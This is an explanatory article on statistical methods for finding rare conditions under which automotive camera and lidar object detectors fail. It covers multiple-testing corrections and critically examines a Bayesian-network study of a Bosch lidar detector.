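# Statistical tests for finding rare conditions in which perception models fail

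## Conditions, errors and significance tests

A perception model uses data from a camera, a radar or a lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses) to describe the surroundings, usually as a list of objects with a box around each. Engineers compare the model's output with a test set, a collection of recordings in which people have marked the real objects, and usually summarize the results as an average. A model with a good average can still do badly at night, in glare, or when a truck hides most of a car.

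To search for weak spots statistically, an analyst picks a condition, which is a describable circumstance of an object or a scene (one recorded moment or short recording, with all the objects in it). The analyst then gathers the test examples that meet the condition, called a slice, and compares the errors in the slice with the errors elsewhere. A slice of thirty or forty objects will often look worse than average by chance alone, and an analyst who goes through hundreds of slices will find some that look much worse.

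### What counts as an error

A detector can miss a real object (a false negative), report an object that isn't there (a false detection), or find an object but put the box in the wrong place. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, a study of a lidar detector at Bosch, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) count all three as performance limitations that can lead to undesired vehicle behaviour, such as braking unnecessarily.

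The cutoff between a detection and a miss for a misplaced box is set by convention. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. A box of the right size that is a third of its length too far forward scores 0.5. At half a length too far forward, it scores 0.33 and no longer counts as a detection under the common threshold of 0.5. A simple tally then counts this one mistake as two errors, a false detection because the box matches no object and a miss because the object has no matching box.

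*TIDE* (2020), a toolbox for analysing detectors, avoids the double count. It sorts errors into six types: wrong class, wrong place, both at once, duplicate box, box on background, and missed object. An object counts as missed only if no misclassified or misplaced box already accounts for it. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) follows the same scheme, with a match threshold of 0.5, and treats a box as background when its overlap with every real object is below 0.1. It estimates an error probability for each predicted box, so it has to leave out missed objects, which have no box to score. Any significance test faces the same problem, because a miss rate is a share of the real objects, while a false-detection rate is a share of the predicted boxes or a number per frame. An analyst therefore needs a separate test for each.

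### How an average hides a weak condition

Let a condition cover a share $s$ of all objects, with miss rate $e_c$ inside it and $e_r$ in the rest. The overall miss rate is then

$$e = s\,e_c + (1-s)\,e_r.$$

If 1% of the objects meet the condition and the detector misses 15% of them and 4.9% of the rest, its overall miss rate is 5.0%. Fixing the weakness completely would lower that rate by only 0.1 percentage points, which engineers might well take for noise.

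Real data show much larger contrasts. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran one camera detector and one lidar detector over 187,544 labelled objects from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Of these objects, 31.2% were missed by both detectors. The rate was 5.2% within 10 metres of the vehicle and 58.3% beyond 50 metres, and it ranged from 23.0% for cars to 46.0% for bicycles. These rates depend on the two detectors and on the overlap threshold (0.3 here, more lenient than usual), but under any plausible choice of detectors and threshold, the overall rate would describe neither nearby objects nor distant ones.

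Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, likewise found that a lidar detector performed better close to the vehicle. They argue that a few overall figures cannot characterise a perception system, because its performance depends on too many outside factors. They add that engineers generally regard events near the vehicle as more critical. An average over all distances therefore combines a few critical misses near the vehicle with many less critical ones farther away.

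Weather and light also have strong effects, at least on detectors trained without bad-weather images. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes, then tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Mean average precision, which accounts for both missed objects and false detections, fell by up to 62.90% at night relative to clear weather. Some of that fall may not be due to darkness, because the clear scenes came from one dataset (BDD100K) and the adverse ones from another (ACDC), so cameras, roads and labelling habits may also have differed.

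### Triggering conditions and the operational design domain

Safety engineers have their own vocabulary for conditions that set off trouble. It comes from the standard ISO 21448, which ISO (2022), the International Organization for Standardization, published under the title *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. The standard deals with hazards that arise although nothing in the vehicle is broken. Sensors and software work exactly as their makers built them, and that is not good enough for the situation. (Broken parts and programming faults belong to an older series of standards, ISO 26262.)

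ISO defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a driving scenario that starts a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. The definition also covers a failure to prevent or detect foreseeable misuse by the driver, which matters little for tests of perception. The condition must activate some insufficiency in the system, such as a limited sensor range, that is harmless until then. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. This does no harm until there is a slower car ahead on a curved road, which the radar then detects late.

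ISO uses the term "potential triggering condition" for a condition that has not yet been shown to cause hazardous vehicle behaviour. Any condition found by a statistical test on recorded data is at first only a potential triggering condition. An excess of missed cars in heavy rain is evidence that the detector is weaker in those recordings, but whether the vehicle then brakes too late also depends on the other sensors and the planning software. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers can confirm a candidate in scenario tests: they add the condition to a scenario, run the driving function, and compare the outcome with its normal performance without the condition. Such a test can change the condition and keep the rest of the scenario fixed, whereas in recordings rain may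 coincide with dusk or with one particular city, which makes its effect harder to isolate. Candidates can also combine, as in the paper's example of heavy snow at night, where snow reduces visibility and road friction while darkness reduces the light.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the maker specifies that an automated system should work. These conditions can concern place, time, surroundings or the system itself, such as its speed. How much a weak slice matters depends on the domain. Poor detection at night is a defect in a system meant for all hours, and the maker can either improve the detector or restrict the function, which ISO lists as a possible remedy. For a system that drives only by day, the same slice matters mainly at dusk, when the vehicle has to detect that it is leaving its domain.

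The standard largely leaves open how to find triggering conditions that nobody has thought of. Adee and colleagues point out that it lists scenario factors as a starting point but provides no concrete method for discovering new ones. ISO has since marked the 2022 edition for revision.

### Rare conditions, high error rates and chance

"Rare failure condition" can mean several things, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

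A condition can be rare in the data without being difficult for the detector. The night-time test images of Mahin and colleagues contain 2,000 cars but only 22 trucks, and their fog images contain 23 buses. Such counts indicate how much evidence there is, and perhaps how often a vehicle will meet the condition, but not how well the detector performs under it.

A safety engineer ultimately cares about effect size, which is how much worse the model does in a condition. But a high observed error rate can mean very little on its own. A detector that misses one object in a slice of four has a 25% miss rate there, but a detector with a 5% miss rate everywhere will miss at least one of four objects about 19% of the time. Among 22 trucks, one more or one fewer miss changes the rate by 4.5 percentage points. Mahin and colleagues conclude that buses are the class most sensitive to weather. They may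 be right, but with 23 buses in fog and 57 at night, the ranking deserves some caution. Their measure of decline also sets every improvement to zero, so it removes chance fluctuations in the detector's favour but keeps unfavourable ones.

A significance test checks whether a difference is larger than chance would explain, but in a large sample even a very small difference can be significant. Suppose a detector usually misses 5,000 of 100,000 objects but misses 5,500 of 100,000 in some condition. If the objects are independent, chance would produce an excess this large far less than once in a billion times. The difference is almost certainly real, but at half a percentage point it may be too small to matter. Cao and colleagues, who use more than 100,000 objects, call the p-value alone uninformative for this reason. They correct for multiple testing and report effect sizes alongside the test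 results.

Adee and colleagues use "rare" in yet another sense, to mean unusual given the circumstances in which an outcome occurred. They compute a p-value for how unusual the outcome is. A detected object is rare in this sense if it was so well hidden that the detector nearly always misses such objects. A small p-value indicates a surprising outcome, which may or may not be an error.

### Testing a single condition

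Suppose a detector misses 5% of all objects in a large test set. In one condition, low sun, it misses 6 of 40 objects, or 15%.

The null hypothesis is the assumption that the test tries to refute. Here it states that low sun makes no difference, so that each of the 40 objects has the usual 5% chance of a miss. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, in this case six misses or more. The binomial distribution gives

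$$p = \sum_{k=6}^{40} \binom{40}{k}\, 0.05^{k}\, 0.95^{40-k} \approx 0.014.$$

Under the null hypothesis, the detector would miss two of the 40 objects on average. The probability of five or more misses would be 4.8%, and the probability of six or more would be 1.4%. At the customary 5% threshold, six misses are a significant excess.

This test is one-sided, since only an excess of misses counts against the null hypothesis. In *Context-Aware Testing*, Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2024) state the problem more generally, using a loss, which can be any score of how wrong a prediction is. Their null hypothesis is that the expected loss in a slice equals the expected loss over all data, and a deviation in either direction counts against it. This two-sided test also flags slices in which the model does better than average, and it is somewhat less able to detect failures than a one-sided test.

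A p-value of 0.014 means that if low sun were harmless, data at least this extreme would occur 1.4% of the time. It is not the probability that low sun is harmless, and any conclusion about low sun also depends on what else the analyst tested. The calculation treats the 40 objects as independent, which they are not if the same car appears in several successive frames.

### Testing two hundred conditions

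Suppose now that low sun is one of 200 conditions, each with 40 objects, and that the detector has no weak condition. At a 5% threshold, each test has up to a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the analyst should expect up to about 10 false alarms. On average, 2.8 of the 200 conditions will show six or more misses. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one condition does so is about 94%. The low-sun result is fairly persuasive on its own, but it is roughly what a search of this size would produce even if the detector had no weak condition.

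The Bonferroni correction, the oldest remedy, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 200 tests, the threshold is 0.05/200 = 0.00025, and the p-value of 0.014 for low sun is more than 50 times larger. Low sun would be significant only if the detector missed at least 9 of the 40 objects.

Correcting for multiple tests reduces power, the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Suppose low sun raises the true miss rate to 15%. The uncorrected test, which needs five misses, detects the weakness 74% of the time, while the corrected test, which needs nine, detects it 14% of the time. More data would help a great deal (18 misses in 120 objects, also 15%, give a p-value of about 0.00003), but data on rare conditions are scarce. Rauba and colleagues write that an uncorrected search through many slices reports false failures, while a corrected search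 overlooks real ones. They conclude that an analyst should test fewer slices and choose them better. But if the search and the test use the same data, the number of tests must include every slice that the analyst looked at before choosing the interesting ones.

### Two error rates and four rules

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, compare two ways of controlling false alarms. Suppose an analyst runs $m$ tests and rejects $R$ null hypotheses, and $V$ of those rejections are false alarms. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm, $P(V \ge 1)$. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among the rejections, $E(V/R)$, with the share set to zero if there are no rejections. This rate is an average over hypothetical repetitions of the analysis, so the actual share in a single analysis can be well above it.

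If no condition is really weak, every rejection is false, and the family-wise error rate equals the false discovery rate. If some conditions are really weak, the false discovery rate is equal or smaller, so a rule that controls it can be more lenient. Benjamini and Hochberg recommend family-wise control where a single false rejection would spoil the overall conclusion. They recommend controlling the false discovery rate for screening, where a second phase follows up the findings and too many false ones would overwhelm it. A search for triggering conditions mostly resembles screening, since experts or further tests examine what it finds. However, neither rate includes the weak conditions that a search misses, which are probably the more serious errors for safety.

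All four common rules start from the p-values in ascending order, $p_{(1)} \le p_{(2)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$, and a chosen level $\alpha$, here 5%.

With $m$ tests, Bonferroni's rule rejects every null hypothesis with a p-value of at most $\alpha/m$. The probability of a false alarm in each test is then at most $\alpha/m$. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the probability of any false alarm is at most $\alpha$, however the tests depend on one another.

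Holm's rule, from 1979, tests the p-values from smallest to largest, comparing $p_{(i)}$ with $\alpha/(m-i+1)$, and stops at the first one that exceeds its limit. The limit rises with each step, but the probability of any false rejection is still at most $\alpha$. Suppose $m_0$ null hypotheses are true. When the procedure reaches the first of them, at least $m_0$ hypotheses have not yet been rejected, so the limit is at most $\alpha/m_0$, and Bonferroni's argument applies to those $m_0$ alone. Holm's rule rejects every hypothesis that Bonferroni's does and sometimes more.

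The Benjamini-Hochberg rule finds the largest $i$ with $p_{(i)} \le i\alpha/m$ and rejects the hypotheses with the $i$ smallest p-values. It controls the false discovery rate. Benjamini and Hochberg interpret the rule as choosing the largest p-value cutoff $a$ for which a cautious estimate of the false share of rejections is at most $\alpha$. The estimate is $am$, the maximum expected number of false alarms at that cutoff, divided by the number of rejections.

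The Benjamini-Yekutieli rule works like the Benjamini-Hochberg rule but has stricter limits, because it divides each one by $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/m$, where $m$ is the number of tests.

An example with ten p-values shows how much the rules differ. The table lists each rule's limit at each rank, with $\alpha = 0.05$. The sum $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/10$ is about 2.93.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
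|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
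| 9 | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |
| Number that pass | 6 (uncorrected) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Without correction, six p-values are below 0.05. Bonferroni's rule leaves two. Holm's rule also leaves two, because the third p-value, 0.012, exceeds its limit of 0.0063 and the procedure stops there. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, the largest p-value within its limit is 0.019, at rank 4, so the four smallest pass. The intuitive reading gives the same answer. A cutoff of 0.019 allows at most 0.19 expected false alarms, which is just under 5% of the four rejections, whereas a cutoff of 0.03 would allow 0.3, or 6% of five rejections. Benjamini-Hochberg also passes every p-value smaller than the largest one within its limit, so a third value of 0.016 would have passed even though it exceeds its own limit.

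How a study corrects for multiple tests can decide its main finding. Benjamini and Hochberg took 15 p-values from a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart-attack patients. Three comparisons passed Bonferroni's limit of 0.0033, but mortality, with a p-value of 0.0095, did not. Mortality had the fourth-smallest p-value, for which Benjamini and Hochberg's own rule set a limit of 0.013, so the drop in mortality counted as a discovery under that rule.

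The lenient Benjamini-Hochberg rule was proved for independent test statistics, but conditions in driving data overlap heavily. An image taken at night in the rain, for example, belongs to both slices. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) extended the proof to a form of positive dependence in which, roughly, the test statistics tend to rise and fall together. Overlapping slices often behave this way, but complementary slices such as night and day do not, because a detector that does worse than its average at night must do better than its average by day. The stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli limits hold under any dependence. The MIT lecture notes *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* explain that the same theory does not require continuous test statistics, so it also applies to counts of missed objects, which are discrete.

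The Benjamini-Yekutieli rule is valid under any dependence between tests, but its limits are strict. Only one p-value in the table passes it, fewer than pass Bonferroni's rule, even though Bonferroni's rule is also valid under any dependence and controls the stricter error rate. The Benjamini-Yekutieli limits exceed Bonferroni's only from the third rank when there are 10 tests, and from the sixth when there are 200, so the rule is useful when many conditions are weak at once. The Benjamini-Hochberg rule also works best in that case, though it depends on it less. Among 200 conditions, the result for low sun, with its p-value of 0.014, would pass the Benjamini-Hochberg rule only if at least 55 other conditions also passed.

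## A lidar detector tested with a Bayesian network

ISO's standard lacks a method for finding unforeseen triggering conditions, and Adee and colleagues tried to supply one in the Bosch lidar study. They had experts model the conditions under which a lidar detector misses cars, then looked for recorded scenes that fitted the model badly. Experts examined those scenes, named conditions that the model seemed to lack, and proposed some of them for another round of testing.

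Unlike in the low-sun example, the null hypothesis here is that the experts' model describes the test data, so small p-values are evidence that the model is incomplete. A condition already in the model can have a very high miss rate without producing any small p-values.

Adee and colleagues first presented the study at a conference in 2021. It extends their earlier lidar paper, which used the same kind of model to map known weaknesses around the vehicle. Adee's doctoral thesis, *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (2023), covers both and adds many details.

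### The experts' network

The model is a Bayesian network, which consists of variables joined by arrows and a table of probabilities for each variable. Each arrow runs from a parent variable to a variable it influences, and the arrows never form a loop. Each table lists the probabilities of a variable's values for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the matching entries from all the tables gives the probability of one combination of values for all the variables.

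The network has seven variables. Weather ($W$) influences the road surface ($R$, wet or dry) and the light ($L$). Road and light influence whether the road produces reflections ($F$). A miss then depends on reflections, on truncation ($T$, whether the car lies partly outside the sensors' field of view) and on occlusion ($O$, how far another object hides it). In symbols,

$$P(\text{miss}, T, O, F, R, L, W) = P(W)\,P(R \mid W)\,P(L \mid W)\,P(F \mid R, L)\,P(T)\,P(O)\,P(\text{miss} \mid T, O, F).$$

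Leaving an arrow out of the network is also an assumption. Here, weather affects misses only through reflections, so the network cannot represent rain causing misses by weakening the laser pulses.

Software can also learn the arrows from data. Adee and colleagues decided against this because the number of possible networks grows exponentially with the number of variables, and because data alone are unreliable for inferring cause and effect. Instead, they relied on the opinions of two lidar experts, who started from ISO's list of scenario factors and were limited by the available labels. The network also quantifies the experts' claims, unlike the exploratory analysis that ISO recommends. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Safety Analysis*, a similar later paper, likewise argues that the methods in the standard often leave out complex relations between causes.

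That paper, published in 2025, criticizes cause trees and exploratory analysis combined with statistics on how often triggering conditions occur. Such statistics can show that rain and reflections are both common, but a Bayesian network can also represent the effect rain has by wetting the road.

### Filling the tables by counting

The test car carried four lidars on the corners of its roof, two Hesai Pandar 64 and two Velodyne Ultra Puck VLP-32C. It recorded mostly on European highways, and a neural network turned the laser measurements into boxes around cars. The labels gave the real cars and most of the conditions, but not which cars the detector missed. Adee and colleagues therefore compared the positions of real and detected boxes and counted a real car as missed if no detection was close enough. Unlike intersection over union, this matching ignores box size. They left out cars beyond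 140 metres along the vehicle's axis or 50 metres to the side, because the detector's training did not extend further.

The size of the dataset is unclear. Adee and colleagues describe it as around 20,000 instances, but they also count 199,645 points for highways and 863 for urban roads, about 200,000 in total. Adee repeats both figures. If each point is an instance (one car with its conditions), the totals differ by a factor of ten, which matters for judging the results.

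A random 80% of the data served for training the network and the other 20% for testing it. Each table entry is a simple proportion,

$$\theta_{x \mid u} = \frac{M[u, x]}{M[u]},$$

where $M[u]$ is the number of training objects with the combination $u$ of parent values, and $M[u,x]$ is the number of those with outcome $x$. If 200 training cars were heavily occluded and the detector missed 140 of them, the estimated miss probability is 0.7. With two states each for truncation and reflection and four for occlusion, the table for misses has 16 combinations. Some will contain very few cars, since truncation was rare. If a combination contains three cars and the detector found all three, the table puts the probability of a miss at zero.

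In the earlier study, Adee and colleagues filled a separate set of tables for each cell of a grid around the vehicle, 20 metres by 10. The detector missed largely occluded cars more often than fully visible ones. In the thesis, rain and reflections raised the miss rate only slightly, and Adee suggests that the recordings contained only light rain.

Adee and colleagues also used the network to predict misses from the labels for weather, occlusion, road and reflection, with accuracies between 71.6% and 76.3%. These accuracies are hard to interpret without the overall miss rate, because if the detector finds 75% of cars, always predicting a detection would be right 75% of the time.

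### Scoring each object

For the search, Adee and colleagues used the table to look up each object's likelihood, which is the probability of what happened to that object. For a missed car, this is the probability of a miss under that car's conditions. For a detected car, it is one minus the probability of a miss under that car's conditions.

The p-value of a test object is then roughly the share of training objects whose likelihood was equally low or lower. The difficulty is ties. With 16 combinations and two outcomes, there are at most 32 different likelihoods for thousands of objects. The study therefore gives each test object a range of p-values, an idea from the scan method of McFowland, Speakman and Neill (2013), in *Fast Generalized Subset Scan for Anomalous Pattern Detection*. Let $M$ be the number of training objects, $M_{\text{lower}}$ the number with a lower likelihood than the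 test object, and $M_{\text{equal}}$ the number with the same likelihood. The range is

$$[p_{\min}, p_{\max}] = \left[\frac{M_{\text{lower}}}{M+1},\; \frac{M_{\text{lower}} + M_{\text{equal}} + 1}{M+1}\right].$$

An object scores 1 if its whole range lies below the significance level $\alpha$ and 0 if its whole range lies above it. If the range straddles the level, the score is the fraction of the range below it,

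$$n_\alpha = \frac{\alpha - p_{\min}}{p_{\max} - p_{\min}}.$$

The score is like the chance that an object would be near enough to the front if the tied objects were lined up in random order. Adee and colleagues set $\alpha$ at 5% only because earlier work on the scan method had used that level.

A small invented example shows what leads to a good score. The training data contain 1,000 cars, and occlusion is the only condition. The detector missed 20 of the 800 unoccluded cars and detected 60 of the 200 heavily occluded ones.

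| Outcome | Training cars | Likelihood | Range of p-values | Score at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unoccluded, missed | 20 | 0.025 | 0.000 to 0.021 | 1 |
| Heavily occluded, detected | 60 | 0.300 | 0.020 to 0.081 | 0.49 |
| Heavily occluded, missed | 140 | 0.700 | 0.080 to 0.221 | 0 |
| Unoccluded, detected | 780 | 0.975 | 0.220 to 1.000 | 0 |

The detector misses 70% of heavily occluded cars, but each miss scores 0 because a miss is the normal outcome under heavy occlusion. Finding such a car is unusual and scores about half a point. If the test data resemble the training data, about 60% of the total score will come from cars that the detector found, and 140 of every 160 misses will score 0.

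Scoring rare outcomes instead of errors makes some sense because the experts already know about heavy occlusion. An unexpected success can also show that the network is missing something, perhaps a sensor position with a view over the obstacle. But a safety engineer mainly wants to find unexpected failures, and would have to discard the successes or score only the misses.

### Flagging scenes for the experts

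Single cars are awkward to review, so the next step groups them by scene. Adee and colleagues add up the scores in each scene and flag it if the sum exceeds 5% of the number of objects:

$$N_\alpha(S) > \alpha\,N(S).$$

A scene with ten cars needs a total above 0.5. In the invented case, one missed unoccluded car is enough to pass that threshold, as are two heavily occluded cars that the detector found. If all ten cars were heavily occluded and the detector missed them all, the scene would score 0 and the experts would not see it.

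The same procedure works for any variable in the network. Adee and colleagues report flagged scenes for misses, occlusion and reflection. Occlusion has no parents in the original network, so the likelihood of each occlusion level is how common that level is, and the test flags scenes with many uncommon levels. The reflection test flags scenes whose reflections are unusual for the road surface and light.

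Over repeated random splits, the method flagged an average of 3.68% of the test scenes ("around 3%" in the paper's conclusion). This is useful in practice because thousands of scenes are too many to study one by one. For each variable, the experts reviewed the flagged scenes from the split that had the most of them.

| Variable tested | Flagged scenes | New condition identified | No new condition identified |
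|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 62 | 33 | 29 |
| Occlusion | 121 | 65 | 56 |
| Reflection | 23 | 13 | 10 |

In the 33 scenes flagged for misses, the experts recorded 90 occurrences of possible conditions, nearly three per scene. Traffic density and vehicle dimensions came up 20 times each, lane discretization 13 times, and vehicle activity (whether a car was parked, stopped or moving) 11 times. The driving context, highway or urban, came up seven times. Rarer entries included construction work and cars loaded on a trailer, and a standard list of conditions could easily omit the latter.

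Eight of the occurrences were labelling errors, which are faults in the test data and cannot trigger anything in the vehicle. Finding them is still useful.

The experts named a condition in 53% of the scenes flagged for misses, 54% of those flagged for occlusion and 57% of those flagged for reflection. The shares are similar even though the three tests differ, which might mean that experts can find a plausible condition in about half of any set of scenes. Adee and colleagues describe no comparison with unflagged scenes, so we can't tell. For example, dense traffic is common on highways, so its 20 occurrences among 62 scenes mean little unless we know how often the experts would have named it in 62 scenes picked at random. Mixing such scenes in with the flagged ones, without telling the experts which were which, would have taken little extra work.

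### Adding a condition and testing again

To test a proposed condition, Adee and colleagues draw an arrow from it to the relevant variable, then refill the tables and recount the flagged scenes. The algorithm labels the proposal valid if the number falls and invalid if it rises. The experts make the final decision, considering the size of the change and how well the data represent the condition. They can also judge the evidence inconclusive.

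The study tested three of the proposed conditions, chosen because they had come up relatively often and labels were available for them. It also tested the original network with truncation removed.

| Variable tested | Change to the network | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | Add traffic density | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Misses | Add driving context | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
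| Misses | Add vehicle activity | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Misses | Remove truncation | +0.45% | Inconclusive |
| Occlusion | Add traffic density | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Reflection | Add traffic density | +7.8% | Rejected |

The experts attributed the small effect of driving context to the data, in which only 863 of about 200,000 points came from urban roads. Vehicle dimensions do not appear among the conditions tested, although they had come up as often as traffic density.

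Adee and colleagues treat traffic density as a confounder because it seemed to affect both occlusion and misses. A confounder is a common cause of two variables that distorts the apparent effect of one on the other. Dense traffic hides cars behind other cars, and it may also make misses more likely in other ways. If it does, simply comparing hidden and visible cars mixes the effect of being hidden with the other effects of dense traffic.

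The thesis corrects for this with a standard adjustment from the causal theory of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The adjusted miss probability at occlusion level $O$ averages over the levels $t$ of traffic density in proportion to how common they are overall:

$$P(\text{miss} \mid do(O)) = \sum_t P(\text{miss} \mid O, t)\,P(t).$$

The unadjusted probability uses $P(t \mid O)$, the traffic mix among cars at that level of occlusion. In one grid cell, the adjustment raised the miss probability for largely occluded cars from 0.79 to 0.95. Adee points out that with an acceptance limit of 0.8, an engineer using the unadjusted figure would have wrongly passed the system. The cell lies 30 to 40 metres to the side of the vehicle, where there may have been few cars, so some of the difference could be noise.

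The thesis also maps misses by traffic density. Compared with light traffic, the detector in dense traffic missed more cars far from the vehicle and fewer close to it. Adee attributes the fewer misses at close range to the larger number of static vehicles nearby in dense traffic. These maps are more direct evidence about traffic density than the count of flagged scenes, because they compare miss rates.

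### How many scenes chance would flag

Suppose the network is correct and the objects are independent. Each then has a 5% chance of a significant result, under the standard assumption set out in *Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs* (2022). In a scene of 10 objects, a single significant object exceeds the limit of 0.5, and the probability of at least one is

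$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

The limit is the average number of significant objects that chance produces, so the actual number will often exceed it. In a scene of 20 objects, the limit is exactly 1, so exceeding it takes two significant objects, and the probability of that happening by chance is 26%. With 19 objects, one is enough, and the probability is 62%. For very large scenes, the probability approaches one half.

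A test at the level of the scene would be stricter. *Anomaly Pattern Detection in Categorical Datasets* (Das, Schneider and Neill, 2008), for example, tests whether a subset of the data contains significantly more anomalies than expected. Under the independence assumption, such a test at the 5% level would require three significant objects out of 10, or four out of 20.

The reported share of 3.68% is still far below 26% or 40%. Adee and colleagues take a small number of flagged scenes as a sign that the test data resemble the training data. This resemblance cannot fully explain the gap, because the calculation above already assumes it.

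Objects in the same scene are not independent because they share weather, light and traffic, so unusual outcomes probably come in clusters. In the extreme case, either every object in a scene is significant or none is, and if all scenes were the same size, only 5% of them would exceed the limit.

Scenes may also have contained few objects. A scene with one object has only a 5% chance of being flagged, and a scene with two has about a 10% chance. If 3.68% is the average over the three tests in the table, the counts imply at most about 1,900 test scenes. A dataset of 20,000 cars would then give a little over two test cars per scene and a chance share of around 10%. A dataset of 200,000 would give more than 20 test cars per scene and a chance share of over a quarter.

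Ties also change the figures, because many objects score a fraction instead of 0 or 1. In the invented case, chance would flag 28% of scenes with 10 cars and 33% of scenes with 20, so these ties make little difference. Other ties would make a large difference. Suppose a detector misses only 0.3% of cars and all cars have the same conditions. Each detected car then scores about 0.047, which keeps a scene without misses just under its limit, so only scenes with a miss exceed it. With 10 cars per scene, that is 3% of scenes. The test for reflections might resemble this case, but the test for misses hardly does, because the maps contain miss probabilities as high as 0.79.

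The 3.68% is therefore neither a false-alarm rate nor evidence that the flagged scenes are special. A simulation could supply the missing baseline by shuffling the outcomes among cars with identical conditions, counting the flagged scenes, and repeating this many times. If the real data produced many more flagged scenes than the shuffled data, or far more extreme ones, some factor outside the network would be affecting the outcomes.

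The dependence on scene size is also a problem for the main finding. The experts named traffic density and vehicle dimensions most often, but by chance alone the rule flags 5% of one-car scenes and 40% of 10-car scenes. Among small scenes, the more crowded ones are therefore more likely to reach the experts even if crowding has no effect on the detector.

Adee and colleagues describe no correction for the number of scenes tested. Even a proper 5% test on 1,900 scenes would produce about 95 false alarms, more than the 62 scenes flagged for misses. They acknowledge that a scene can be flagged by pure chance, and they rely on expert review to identify such cases. The experts classed 29 of the 62 scenes as "acceptable random occurrences". This is reasonable for screening, provided that the experts can recognise a chance result. Adee and colleagues add that this verdict shows only that the experts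 could not suggest a triggering condition, not that there was none. The experts are at least as likely to make the opposite error and see a condition where there was only chance, and the review offers little protection against this.

### The random split and the missing distance

Adee and colleagues state that the method assumes the training data contain no scenes of the rare kind and the test data contain some. A random split makes both assumptions less likely to hold. If the data contain three scenes of a rare kind and each has an 80% chance of going into training, the probability that none does is $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. The tables will therefore nearly always reflect some of the rare cases that the test is supposed to flag as surprising.

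The random split also puts related data in both the training and test sets. In the earlier study, Adee and colleagues note that the recordings were made in sequence at the same places, so the two sets are highly correlated and the test may overstate accuracy. In the later study, they propose repeating the random split many times. This shows how much the results vary with the split, but every split still draws on the same recordings. Keeping whole drives or regions out of training would come closer to the stated assumptions.

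Another problem is that the network does not account for the detector's better performance close to the vehicle, which the grid in the earlier study captured. According to Adee, the search for new conditions does not use the grid, and its network has no variable for distance. A fully visible car 130 metres away therefore has the same estimated miss probability as one 10 metres away. When the detector misses the distant car, the miss counts as a surprise, although it could have been predicted from the earlier maps.

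The only novelty in some of the flagged scenes may thus be that the cars are far away. Distance could also account for part of the traffic effect, if the recorded cars tend to be nearer or farther away in dense traffic than in light traffic. Adee and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a missing third variable may explain the apparent effect of traffic density. They suggest that understanding the real-world causes can partly solve such problems.

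### Interpreting a fall in flagged scenes

The p-values in this method are ranks among the training objects, and about 5% of any ranking lies in its lowest 5%. If the test data resemble the training data, the scores of all test objects will therefore add up to about 5% of their number, whichever conditions the network contains. Adding a condition changes which objects score highly but barely changes the total, so a drop of a quarter or a half in flagged scenes does not by itself show that the improved network explains more of the data.

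The number of flagged scenes depends on how the significant cars are distributed among the scenes. If there are 100 scenes of 10 cars each and 50 of the cars are significant, the rule flags 50 scenes when each significant car is in a different scene, but only five when they are all packed into five scenes. Adding a condition can therefore reduce the number of flagged scenes if the outcomes that count as unusual are then concentrated in fewer scenes. Even a condition that really matters can increase the number if those outcomes are more scattered.

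Suppose the detector misses many visible cars in dense traffic. A network that leaves out traffic density assigns these misses a low probability, so many of the least probable 5% of outcomes come from crowded scenes. Adding traffic density to the network raises the probability of these misses, and other outcomes replace them in the lowest 5%, possibly from many different scenes.

Some of the changes also amount to very few scenes. Across the 62 scenes that the experts reviewed, the change for driving context comes to fewer than three scenes and the change for truncation to less than one. The experts rightly called both inconclusive, but the increase for reflection is only about two scenes out of 23, which by the same reasoning hardly justifies rejecting anything. Traffic density would remove about 15 of the 62 scenes flagged for misses and about 60 of the 121 flagged for occlusion. The effect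 on occlusion is too large to be sampling noise, but it is also the least surprising, since a crowded road hides more cars.

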